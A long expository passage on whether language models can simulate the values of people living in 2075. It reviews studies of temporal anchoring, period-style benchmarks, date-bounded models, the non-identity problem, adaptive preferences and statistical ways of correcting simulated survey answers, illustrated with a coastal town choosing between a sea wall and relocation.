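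The score is also unstable when opinion hardly changes. If support rises only from 40% to 41%, a simulation that gives 43% scores −2, although it is off by only two points. Researchers can calculate the score only for dates that have passed, because the formula requires the later answers.

### Why a model might lean towards the present

A model's training data contains nothing written after its knowledge cutoff, and much of it comes from recent decades, when people began to write so much online. Some of the data is also undated, which *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) suggests may be one reason models have trouble setting later knowledge aside. A model trained on an undated opinion is less likely to learn when people held it.

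The training that turns a model into a helpful assistant may fix some values more firmly than others. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven models two standard psychology questionnaires about morals and values. Each model answered as 200 personas with randomly chosen ages, religions, jobs and countries. On average, about 60% of the answers fell on a single option out of six. A new set of personas produced an almost identical pattern of answers.

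They measured this stubbornness with an inertia index:

I = 1 − H ÷ log₂ 6

where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread over the six options. The index is 0 if the personas spread evenly and 1 if they all agree. If half chose one option and half chose another, H would be 1 and the index about 0.61. On questions about fairness and about harming others, the models averaged 0.50 and 0.46. On loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and purity, they averaged between 0.17 and 0.20.

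Religion, by contrast, had a large effect on how much personas valued tradition. In the three models that Lee and colleagues checked for this, the average score was 2.48 out of 6 for personas without a religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had only a small effect on universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare. A simulated resident of 2075 could therefore be more or less traditional, depending on her persona prompt, while her views on harm and fairness stayed much like every other persona's. That would be a serious limitation if the town's ideas about fairness change.

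A narrow spread may be accurate, since most real people also dislike cruelty to animals. The index can't show whether it is, because it doesn't compare the personas with a human sample. Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to training on human feedback and partly to Western-leaning text. But all seven models had received that feedback training, so the study could not isolate its effect. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

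Letting the personas talk to one another may not change their values much. Personas seldom changed their values in the simulated societies of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), which used three models. The paper also cites psychological research showing that real adults' values are fairly stable, so this could be realistic for one person over a few conversations. But a town's values can also change as children and newcomers replace people who die or leave. A simulation in which the same hundred personas talk for fifty imaginary years would miss this.

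A model's values can also differ from those of both present and future people. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, had GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4 choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger reward later, up to 27,000 tokens for waiting three more years. GPT-3.5's choices depended on the length of the delay and not on the size of the reward. GPT-4 took the reward into account but was still much less patient than people in earlier studies, even when it explained its reasoning before choosing. Developers have since replaced both models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. But a simulated resident with that impatience would undervalue benefits thirty years away, and this would reflect neither the values of people today nor those of people in 2075.

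Finally, present-day people wrote every description of the future in a model's training data. Novels that invent new machines but keep the manners of the author's own time push the model towards anchoring, while campaigners' writing that assumes everyone will soon agree with them pushes it towards overshooting. The official who writes the persona prompt adds another present-day view.

### Sending a model back to 1913

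Researchers can test whether a model can write from a perspective other than the present by asking it to imitate writing from the past, where real texts are available for comparison. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. GPT-4o continued a 1913 paragraph about the use of cold light in photography with remarks on wildlife and candid pictures of people.

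A smaller model trained to estimate when a passage was written mostly dated the real passages to the early twentieth century and GPT-4o's to the twenty-first. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples from the period instead of one did not help. After fine-tuning a smaller version of GPT-4o on about two thousand passages, the estimated dates of its passages closely matched those of the real books.

Human readers were harder to convince. The researchers wrote questions on subjects that people understood differently before the First World War, such as beriberi, which many doctors then blamed on a fungus. For each question, expert readers saw four unlabelled answers and tried to pick the one from a period book. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time and GPT-4o's 10% of the time. If the answers had been indistinguishable, they would have chosen each about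 25% of the time. Up to a fifth of some models' answers also contained disclaimers that a writer in 1914 would have had no reason to add, such as that something was not yet known.

Newer models write period prose far better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies who is answering. One asks how the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu, writing in 1922, would have described the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the way. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial commission of 1882, which gave Macaulay the credit. So a model can get the period roughly right and still give a view that Basu did not hold.

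| Model | Average error in the date its style suggests | Score for writing what such a person might have written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 years too late | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 years too late | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 7 years too late | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 years too late | 71.4 |

The anchoring formula shows the size of the change. If the present is 2026 and a question is set in 1884, a style that is 79 years too late has moved back only 63 of the 142 years, so its anchoring is about 0.56. A style that is four years too late scores about 0.03.

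These figures measure style. Content, shown in the second column, has improved less, and real period answers average 90 on that scale. Underwood and colleagues found that the newest models tend to exaggerate whatever differs from present-day norms. The characters they write for nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels would not, and the women are too pious. This overshooting has become more visible as anchoring has shrunk. The reasoning models tested could often detect the problem. When choosing between a poor answer of their own and the real one, they picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time.

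The benchmark has some weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models judged the content of the answers, and the texts come mostly from people educated enough to publish. The benchmark also tests single answers, so it does not show whether a model could reproduce the share of Victorians who held each view. Most importantly, today's models were trained on a great deal of nineteenth-century writing and none from 2075. GPT-6 Astra's success with 1884 therefore does not show that it can simulate people whose writing was not in its training data.

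### Slipping back into the present

A model that starts in the right period may not stay in it. Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, using about 1.5 million short chains of questions. The first question in a chain sets a date, for example by asking who ran Apple in 1998, and a later one might ask what products that person oversaw, without repeating the year. When the correct answer for that date differed from today's, they counted how often the model gave today's answer.

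Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so 2% to 8% of the time when the earlier answers in the conversation were correct. ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 16% to 23% of the time, although ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more questions correctly than any of the open-weight models. When these three had to build on their own earlier answers, the rate rose to between 22% and 28%. Atri and colleagues suspect that models with a better grasp of present-day facts are less able to set them aside.

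The questions concerned facts about public figures and institutions, not values, and newer models may do better. Still, if an official establishes that it is 2075 and then chats for half an hour, the simulated person could gradually start answering like someone from the present. Repeating the date in each question would be an easy precaution.

Telling a model to forget what it knows has mixed results. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* told three models to answer as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date. This worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly for a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when the later event mattered indirectly. For instance, a model told that its knowledge stops in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as planned, because it is supposed not to know about the pandemic that delayed them. Models that reason before answering did much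 better on these indirect questions, with OpenAI's o3 succeeding roughly 50% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 70%. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tried similar instructions with nine models on 470 forecasting questions and found that they failed to simulate ignorance.

Anchored values are likely to behave more like the pandemic than like a plain fact. Nobody asks a simulated resident whether she shares the assumptions of the 2020s, but they affect her answers on other subjects, such as what counts as a decent home.

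### Models that stop at a chosen date

Developers train a historically bounded model only on text written before a chosen date, so it has no later knowledge to forget. Underwood and colleagues used one called GPT-1914, trained on books from 1880 to 1914. It matched the style of the period much better than GPT-4o did but wrote less coherently. Other developers have since built larger models, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the same idea to classical Chinese.

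Keeping later knowledge out of a historical model takes a lot of work. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, mostly from digitised library books, and removed ownership stamps, web addresses and notes by modern editors. Teaching the model to follow instructions could also have introduced modern knowledge, because the example replies usually come from living people or modern models. The researchers therefore accepted only replies made of words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

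To test the result, they measured the probability that several models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The bounded models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while the probabilities from Llama 3.1, a modern model, changed little across the centuries. But later knowledge can still leak into a bounded model. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, a larger bounded model whose text is supposed to end in 1930, correctly named the American president of 1936.

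Even a bounded model can lean towards its own present. In Chronologic, the chat version of Talkie wrote in a style that was on average about 13 years too late when asked for answers from particular years between 1831 and 1930. Underwood and colleagues think this is because publishers produced more books towards the end of the period, so Talkie learned more from the 1920s than from the 1840s. This suggests that an uneven supply of text is enough to cause anchoring, even without knowledge of later events.

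Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that talking to a bounded model does not establish what the population of its period believed. The model reflects what publishers printed and libraries kept, so a model of 1913 would probably represent a town's hotel owners better than their laundry staff.

Developers can build a bounded model with the knowledge of 1913 by leaving out everything written since. No equivalent exists for 2075, because it would require fifty years of writing that does not exist yet. If today's models generated that writing, it would only repeat their existing assumptions.

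### Has anyone tested personas from 2050 or 2100?

Researchers do not appear to have published a direct test of how the values of simulated future people compare with today's. Nobody can check the accuracy of those values yet, but it would be easy to test whether a persona's answers change with the date in the prompt. A researcher could put the same survey questions to personas from 2026, 2050 and 2100 and compare the results.

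The closest test is in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which had seven models simulate respondents to an annual survey of people who monitor organisations' computers for attacks. The survey results covered 2017 to 2025, except 2020. The simulated answers stayed much the same while the real ones changed, and they fitted the real answers poorly throughout. The fit was no better for years before a model's knowledge cutoff than for years after it. The date seems to have made little difference to the simulated answers, which is discouraging because the models' training data could have covered most of those years. But the survey asked about tools and staffing, so the results may not apply to moral change. The models also fitted every year poorly, which makes this a weak test of anchoring to the present in particular.

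*SocioBench* (2025) provides some evidence to the contrary. It used Llama 3.3 to predict answers to two rounds of an international social survey on each of seven topics, with the rounds often about ten years apart. Accuracy on religion differed by about two percentage points between 2008 and 2018, so the model did not do markedly worse with the older round. However, its accuracy averaged only about 39% in the earlier rounds, so similar accuracy at both dates may just mean it predicted both poorly. Ten years is also a short time for values to change, and the model's training text could cover both rounds.

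Together, these results make it likely that simulated people of 2075 will share many of today's values, especially on harm and fairness. They do not show that simulated people simply hold today's values. The newest models exaggerate how much people in the past differed from people today, and might do the same with people in the future. A council would have no better reason to trust a large simulated shift in values by 2075 than a small one.

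### People do it too

Living people also struggle to imagine another time's values, their own included. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described one such error in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). People understand that their tastes will change but underestimate how much, as when someone who shops while hungry buys too much food for the week. In the simplest version of their model, a person's prediction is a weighted average of her future and present tastes. Applied to shares of opinion, that is

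predicted = (1 − a) × later + a × present

If a is 0.8, the town's prediction would be 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 40 = 43%. The weight a is the same quantity as the anchoring score, so researchers could compare people and models on the same scale.

For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people how much their personality, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or how much they would change in the next ten. People of all ages reported more past change than they expected in the future. Some may have misremembered how much they had changed, but the result suggests that a thirty-year-old councillor would be poor at predicting what she will value at seventy-nine.

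People can make a different kind of error about the past. Many believe that people used to be kinder and more honest than they are now, though repeated surveys give little sign of such a decline. Yakura and colleagues studied this "illusion of moral decline" by having 240 people talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and then guess whether the model would judge various situations as good or bad. Afterwards, those who had talked with Talkie showed less of the illusion than those who had talked with GPT-5.5. The result concerns participants' beliefs about the past, and the two models differed in much more than their dates, including how fluently they wrote.

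*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), which discusses experiments on technologies that do not exist yet, raises the same problem for human participants. People struggle to predict their feelings even in familiar situations, and these participants must imagine an unfamiliar technology in an unfamiliar society. Asking today's residents to play the residents of 2075 would therefore not remove the anchoring to today's values.

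Experts may not be much better at forecasting social change. In a 2023 study led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, teams of social scientists forecast monthly changes in American wellbeing, political polarisation, prejudice and similar measures over one year. On average, they did no better than simple statistical methods, such as assuming that the future would resemble the past average. The council needs forecasts that reach fifty years ahead.

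A forecast of no change is a useful comparison for any simulation. If today's survey gives 40% and the simulated residents of 2075 give 43%, a council has learned little beyond the survey result. If they give 70%, the council should look for the reasons in the output, such as a predicted flood or a change in who lives there, and consider whether those reasons would be persuasive without the number.

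## Is there a fact about what future people will want?

The anchoring score requires a single later answer to compare a simulation with, such as 55% of residents in 2075 putting wildlife before property. But that percentage might depend on whether the town has spent fifty years behind a sea wall or has moved uphill and let its old streets flood. If so, the council has no single figure to aim at when it needs one.

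The argument that there may be nothing to simulate has four premises:

1. What people want depends partly on where they grow up, what they are used to and who their neighbours are.
2. The council's choice will change all of these for the residents of 2075.
3. The council has not chosen yet.
4. The council wants the simulation to help it choose.

If all four are true, no single set of preferences exists that a simulation could report to the council before the vote.

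Few would dispute that upbringing shapes what people want, but the council's choice will affect some preferences more than others. A vote about the wall will probably have little effect on the music people like in 2075 and a large effect on how they feel about living near the sea. Unfortunately, the argument is strongest for the question the council most wants to ask.

Some philosophers deny that the future is open. They think statements about 2075 are already true or false, including statements about how the council will vote, so there is already a fact about what the residents will want. Even if they are right, the council can't use that fact to decide how to vote, because it depends on how the council votes.

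However, the argument does not rule out definite facts about what residents would want if the council built the wall, or about what they would want if it relocated the town. The question "What will the residents of 2075 prefer?" is incomplete unless it specifies a policy, so the official has to ask it separately for each one.

### Asking once for each policy

Suppose that a perfectly accurate simulation gives these invented results.

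| What the council does | Residents of 2075 who favour the wall | Residents of 2075 who favour relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the wall | 70% | 30% |
| Relocates the town | 30% | 70% |

If the prompt describes a resident of the relocated town, 70% of the simulated residents endorse relocation. If it describes a resident who lives behind the wall, 70% endorse the wall. Both results are correct, and neither helps the council to choose. The difference between the rows measures how much opinion depends on the policy:

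dependence = support for relocation if the town relocates − support for relocation if it builds the wall = 70 − 30 = 40 points

A dependence of 0 means the policy makes no difference to opinion. The measure is useful only alongside the shares, because several patterns are possible.

| Support for relocation if the wall is built | Support for relocation if the town relocates | Dependence | What it means for the council |
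|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 40 | Either choice will please most of the people who live with it |
| 70% | 80% | 10 | Most residents will favour relocation whatever happens |
| 70% | 30% | −40 | Most residents will regret either choice |

The official's original hundred statements cover only one of the two possible futures, because the complaints about the wall's upkeep show that the model simulated people living with the wall. Their support for relocation is useful to know, but without the views of people living on the hill, the council cannot tell whether relocation is better or whether each group would prefer what the other has. A person deciding whether to become a parent can face a similar difficulty, since the choice may change what she values.

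### Different people, not just different opinions

The council's choice will also affect who is alive to have an opinion. *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1983), argues that each person grows from a particular pair of cells, so a couple who conceive a month later have a different child. Large policies change whom people marry and when they conceive, and small events can too. Parfit's example is the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He thought it plausible that after two centuries, nobody alive under one of two rival energy policies would have been born under the other.

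By 2075 this process will be only partly complete. The vote can change the opinions of a child who is six today, but not her identity. Many of the younger residents, however, will have parents who met because of where the town was.

This leads to the non-identity problem. Suppose the council builds the wall and it fails in 2080, flooding the home of a 20-year-old woman whose life is otherwise good. She can't truthfully complain that she would have been better off if the council had relocated, because she would probably never have been born. If instead the wall fails because an inspector skipped a check in 2079, he has harmed her in the ordinary sense, because she would have existed anyway.

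The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes three beliefs that conflict. The first is that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody. The second is that bringing a person into a life that is worth living but unavoidably flawed doesn't make things worse for that person. The third is that some choices to do this are clearly wrong. Most philosophers accept that at least one of these beliefs must be false, and they most often reject the first.

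Parfit rejected it too. He imagined two medical programmes, each of which would prevent a thousand children a year from being born with the same disability. One treats women who are already pregnant, and so helps particular children. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so that different children are born. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. To explain why, he proposed that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than those who might have lived instead. He admitted that this principle was unfamiliar and that he had no adequate reply to people who rejected it.

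If the council accepts the principle, it can compare life behind the wall with life on the hill even though different people would be living there. It would have to judge how well each group would live, which is different from reporting what either group prefers.

The non-identity problem is more awkward for a simulated voice. In a note, Parfit excluded from his conclusion some relations that hold only between particular people, such as promising, friendship and political representation. The simulated residents who complain about the wall belong to a future in which the town has one. If the council relocates in response, many of the younger people they represent will never be born. The council can still learn something from the complaint, but it is hard to say on whose behalf it was made, let alone who could have authorised it.

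Parfit also discussed a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient's sight but leaves a scar, and who deserves no blame for deciding without consulting her. The patient had wishes before the operation that her family could report, but a resident who has not been born has no earlier wishes for a model to reconstruct.

### Content with a loss they never knew

Suppose the wall would cover the town's beach. By 2075 hardly anyone remembers swimming there, and most residents say they don't miss it. A council that counted this as approval would be relying on an opinion its own wall had produced.

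In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster called this kind of preference adaptive, meaning that people adjust what they want to what they can have. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If policy only has to satisfy the fox's wants, keeping the grapes from him leaves him no worse off. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so it is hard to use his opinion to justify withholding them. Elster's essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* raises the same difficulty for every variety of utilitarianism, the family of theories that judges choices by the total or average welfare they produce.

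Martin Krieger took the idea much further in the 1970s, in an article called "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" He argued that people learn to value rare natural places and that public policy can influence what they learn. He wrote that plastic trees could do more to give people "the feeling that they are experiencing nature". The philosopher Mark Sagoff, in *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, agreed with Krieger but treated his point as a *reductio ad absurdum* of defending nature by the satisfaction it gives people. If satisfaction is all that matters, a government can either protect the forest or teach people to be happy without it, and should choose whichever is cheaper.

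A simulation makes this mistake easy, because an official can make almost any loss look acceptable by giving the persona a birth date late enough that she never knew what the town gave up.

Not every adapted preference is suspect. People who grow up on the hill may come to love the view, and it would be strange to dismiss that preference because they would have felt differently elsewhere. One possible test is whether a person would stand by her preference after learning how she came to have it. The official could describe the lost beach to the simulated residents and ask them again, but their answers would only be the model's guess about how adapted people respond to such news.

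### Wants that survive either choice

The most direct reply to the argument is to look for preferences that hold under every policy the council is considering. The official would run the simulation for both policies and keep only the answers that a majority gives under each. Suppose more than 90% of the simulated residents want a school in the town and object to inheriting a large debt, whether they live behind the wall or on the hill. The council could use these answers to rule out a wall whose upkeep would consume the school budget, or an equally expensive relocation. It still would not know whether to build a cheaper wall or relocate.

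A preference can also pass this test but fail under a policy that nobody included, such as raising the houses on stilts. The larger worry is that a poor simulation can pass more easily than a good one. If the model is anchored to present-day values and gives the same answers whatever the prompt says about the wall, the preferences will look robust. The official should therefore include a question on which the two groups ought to disagree, such as whether a house near the sea is a good place to raise children. If the answers to that question are the same under both policies, agreement on the others is weak evidence that the preferences are robust.

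### Interests instead of wants

Another reply is to ask what will be good for future people rather than what they will want. The economist Robert Solow argued in a 1991 lecture that, because we know little about later people's tastes or technology, we owe them not any particular thing but the capacity to be as well off as we are. In *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, Barry (1997) argued that we owe later generations equal opportunity and not merely satisfied preferences, partly because preferences can adapt to a damaged environment.

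Solow thought that people can often replace one asset with another, so the town might be entitled to cover its beach if it left enough good housing, savings and schools. On Barry's approach, the council would also have to consider which opportunities disappear with the beach, even if nobody in 2075 complains about losing them.

If the council thinks about interests when deciding on the wall, it can compare each plan's chance of a catastrophic flood, its upkeep costs and the choices it leaves open. The town could build the wall and still relocate in 2050, although it would then have more buildings to abandon, but it could hardly return after giving up its harbour. Engineers and accountants can study most of this without a simulated resident.

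Interests vary less than tastes. But once both plans are safe and affordable, people will still disagree about things like living by the sea and keeping old neighbours together, and their interests in these depend partly on what they care about. The council could ask a model to judge, but the model might default to its own position, as models seemed to do with the fictional American voters.

### Averaging over possible towns

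The council could also accept that it doesn't know which population will exist, and average over the possibilities. Suppose that it gives a probability *p* to building the wall. Using the figures in which each choice pleases its own residents, the expected support for relocation is

expected support = p × 30% + (1 − p) × 70%

If the council already leans towards relocation and sets *p* at 0.2, average support for relocation is 62%. If it leans towards the wall and sets *p* at 0.8, average support is 38%. Because *p* describes the council's own intentions, the average only measures what the council was already going to do.

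Probabilities are more useful for things the council doesn't control. For example, engineers might give a 40% chance that the sea will rise fast, and a simulation might estimate support for relocation if it does and if it doesn't.

| | If the council builds the wall | If the council relocates the town |
|---|---|---|
| Sea rises fast (40% chance) | 80% | 90% |
| Sea rises slowly (60% chance) | 20% | 60% |
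| Average | 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44% | 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72% |

On average, most residents would still favour the choice they live with, since 56% of those behind the wall would favour it. But the separate rows show that if the sea rises fast, a majority will favour relocation whatever the council does, and if it rises slowly, opinion will follow the council's choice. The council would therefore have good reason to pay for better sea-level forecasts before commissioning more simulated opinions.

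Averaging becomes harder if the two towns would differ in size. Suppose 10,000 people would live behind the wall, 70% of them content, while the hill has room for only 8,000, 80% of them content. The wall would result in more contented people (7,000 compared with 6,400), but relocation would satisfy a larger share. Parfit found choices that change how many people will exist much more puzzling than choices that change only who they are. He rejected the popular view that only the average matters, but did not yet have a replacement.

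### Can a simulated voice make itself true?

In the discussion so far, only the council's vote shapes what future people want. The simulation might also shape what they want, if it changes the views of people alive now. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can shift people's moral judgments. They instructed one chatbot, built on GPT-4o, to reason from moral rules and another to reason from outcomes.

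In their first experiment, 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again. Harming someone produced a better overall result in half of the dilemmas but not in the other half. Comparing the two kinds let the researchers score each person's attachment to rules and to outcomes separately.

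Immediately after the discussions, people who had talked with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than people who had talked with the outcome-based one. The outcome-based group scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that used no chatbot. Each chatbot again moved people towards its own principles. Everyone then rated eleven new policies that the chatbots had not been set to discuss, including compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. The rise in attachment to rules was linked to a lower intention to vote for each of the eleven. Lyu and colleagues think this is because people who are anxious not to break a moral rule prefer to leave things as they are. Greater attachment to outcomes had no consistent effect on the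 ratings.

The findings have limits. People discussed the same dilemmas that the researchers used to measure their morality, so some may have remembered arguments about those cases without changing their general outlook. The first experiment had no group without a chatbot, and the second had no follow-up. The link to policy views comes from a statistical analysis that assumes nothing else connects a person's attachment to rules with her views on the policies. Neither chatbot played a person from the future, although opinion at the Mechelen workshop shifted after participants met one that did.

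Nobody has shown that such a shift can last for fifty years or pass from parents to children. But to affect the residents of 2075, it would only have to last until the council votes. Suppose that simulated residents who favour relocation persuade two undecided councillors, and relocation wins by one vote. People then grow up on the hill, and a survey in 2075 finds that 70% of them favour relocation, as the simulation predicted. If the simulated residents had favoured the wall and tipped the vote towards it, the survey would have found 70% support for the wall, and the simulation would have looked just as accurate.

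## Can a simulation be tested before the people it describes exist?

A simulation that sways the council's vote could look accurate in 2075 only because it helped shape what the residents want. The council also needs its evidence before it votes. Statisticians have a good way to measure a simulation's error when they can ask the people it describes, but they can't yet ask the residents of 2075.

### Correcting a simulation with 200 interviews

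Suppose a simulation of all 3,000 tenants puts support for relocation at 62%. The council interviews 200 tenants, picked at random, and finds 52% in favour. The simulated versions of those same 200 people give 61%. The simulation is about 9 points too high, so the council can take that error off its figure for all the tenants:

corrected estimate = simulated mean + average gap between human and simulated answers = 0.62 + (0.52 − 0.61) = 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53

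Survey statisticians have long used corrections like this. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends them to any predictive model, however biased, because the interviews measure the bias. The corrected figure is one point above the 52% from the interviews alone because simulated support for relocation was one point lower among the 200 interviewed tenants (61%) than among all tenants (62%).

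The 95% margin of error has two parts:

margin = ± 1.96 × √(variance of the gaps ÷ people interviewed + variance of the simulated answers ÷ people simulated)

With 200 interviews, the first part of the margin is much larger than the second, so the margin would hardly shrink if the council simulated three million tenants instead of 3,000.

How much the simulation improves on interviews alone depends on how well it predicts individuals. If it explains a share R² of the variation in people's answers, *n* interviews combined with the simulation are about as informative as *n* ÷ (1 − R²) interviews alone. With an R² of 0.10, the council's 200 interviews would be about as informative as 222.

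Gains from language models have been smaller in practice. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions about opinions and health from two large American surveys. Statistical models trained on survey answers made the samples as informative as samples 7% to 12% larger for estimating averages. The best language models added under 3%, which would make the council's 200 interviews as informative as about 206. Language models did better when there were no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rated their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers. That matters to a council with a new question, but the council still has to do the interviews.

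### The term nobody can fill in

For the residents of 2075, the official has the simulated 62% but no interviews to check it against. The gap between that figure and what interviews would show could be −9 points, +20 points or zero.

Simulating more residents makes this worse in one respect, because the result looks more certain. A hundred simulated residents give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way and a million give about 0.1, but both margins describe only how precisely the official knows the model's own average. To avoid this false precision, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes limiting the number of simulated answers so that the margin is wide enough to include the model's error. For yes-or-no questions, the limit also estimates how many real respondents the model is worth. Finding the limit requires real answers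 to compare with.

If the simulation is 9 points too high for today's residents, the council can't simply subtract 9 points from the figure for 2075. The basic correction method assumes that the people interviewed and the people simulated come from the same population. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of difference between the two, but Wei and Zhu state that it is meant to make estimates about one population more precise and does not justify extrapolating to another.

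*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the correction works only if the errors among the people interviewed are typical of the errors among everyone else. In its tests on American house prices, when prices were missing for reasons connected with the prices themselves, every method gave biased results, even one that used only the real prices. The residents of 2075 are missing because they have not been born or grown up yet, and when people grow up has a lot to do with what they think. A simulation anchored to present-day values might need no correction for today's residents but a large one for those of 2075.

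A milder version of the problem arises whenever researchers plan a new survey. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) notes that the usefulness of a model's predictions depends on human answers that the researchers have not collected yet. They can guess how useful the predictions will be, and a bad guess only makes the survey less efficient, because they then interview people and use the answers to correct the estimate. The council cannot interview the residents of 2075 before it votes, so it cannot correct its estimate this way.

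The council can test the simulation on people who can answer, then decide whether to believe that the result also holds for people who do not exist yet.

### Forecasts that need no language model

Any such test needs a baseline forecast for the simulation to beat. In the town's invented wildlife figures, the share of people putting wildlife before property rose from 25% in 1975 to 40% today. Suppose today's adults fall into three equal age groups, and wildlife comes first for 52% of those aged 18 to 42, 42% of those aged 43 to 67 and 26% of those 68 or older. An official could use these figures to make three forecasts for 2075 by hand.

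| Forecast | Assumption | Share putting wildlife first in 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Opinion stays where it is | 40% |
| Straight line | Opinion gains another 15 points, as it did in the last fifty years | 55% |
| Cohort replacement | People keep their views for life, and new adults think like today's youngest | 52% |

Cohort replacement is the most interesting of these because it can predict change even if nobody changes their mind. By 2075, today's youngest adults will be the oldest age group, and people who are now children or unborn will make up the two younger groups.

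Forecasters compare a prediction with a baseline using a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the simulation ÷ error of the baseline)

If a survey in 2031 finds 44%, a simulation that predicted 43% is off by one point and a forecast of no change is off by four. The skill score is one minus the simulation's error divided by the no-change forecast's error, or 1 − 1 ÷ 4 = 0.75. A score of zero means the simulation did no better than the no-change forecast, and a negative score means it did worse.

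Baselines this crude can be hard to beat. The social scientists in Grossmann's forecasting study did no better on average than simple statistical methods. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to make machine-learning models perform well on data from later months and years. They averaged versions of a model trained at different times, and they also extrapolated the trend in its parameters. The tasks included summarising news, sorting academic papers and guessing gender from old yearbook photographs. For some tasks, the best extrapolation step went backwards along the trend, and no method consistently did better than using the latest version of the model.

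These were small models, and extrapolating a model's settings is very different from forecasting a town's values. But the difficulty is general. Without later data or solid knowledge of what drives the change, the future can differ from the past in any way.

### Predicting the next wave of a survey

In a backtest, a model predicts a past outcome using only what was available before it. Ideally, the council would take a model whose training text ended in, say, 2024, have it predict the results of a 2026 values survey, and calculate its skill against all three pencil forecasts. A good score would show that the model can anticipate change over a couple of years. To rely on it for 2075, the council would have to assume that whatever drove the change will keep working the same way for another half century.

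Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Beyond Static Snapshots*. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups by sex, age, education and income, and recorded each group's most common answer to each question. They fine-tuned five small open models to predict a group's answer in the 2011–12 survey from its answer about five years earlier. They then tested the models on predicting the 2017–18 answers from the 2011–12 answers.

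| Information given to the model | American groups (GLM4-9B) | Chinese groups (Qwen3-14B) |
|---|---|---|
| The group's description only | 54% | 60% |
| Also its previous answer, with fine-tuning | 76% | 71% |
| Also news events from the years in between | 80% | 82% |

The scores give partial credit for near misses on ten-point questions. The improvement is large, but the comparison doesn't include a forecast of no change. The prompt contains the group's previous answer, so a model could score well by copying it. If 80% of the answers stayed the same from one survey to the next, a model that copied every answer would score at least 80% without any ability to predict change.

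Some of the results are consistent with the models copying earlier answers. The models sometimes did better on questions that were not in their training data than on those that were, at least for China, and Pi and colleagues suggest that this may be because some values there were relatively stable. Copying is accurate when answers are stable. Pi and colleagues also report that their models captured how much each group's answers shifted, which copying could not do. But some of those shifts may be noise. One American group contained nine people in the first survey, eight in the second and nine in the third, so a single respondent could change its most common answer.

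To predict 2017, the model also received news events from 2012 to 2016, which a forecaster in 2011 could not have known. The choice of events mattered a great deal. For the Chinese groups, a model without fine-tuning scored about 72% with the three events that the matching software ranked as most relevant, 67% with no events and 50% with three random ones. Somebody simulating 2075 would have to guess the events of the next fifty years, and wrong guesses might well give worse results than no events at all.

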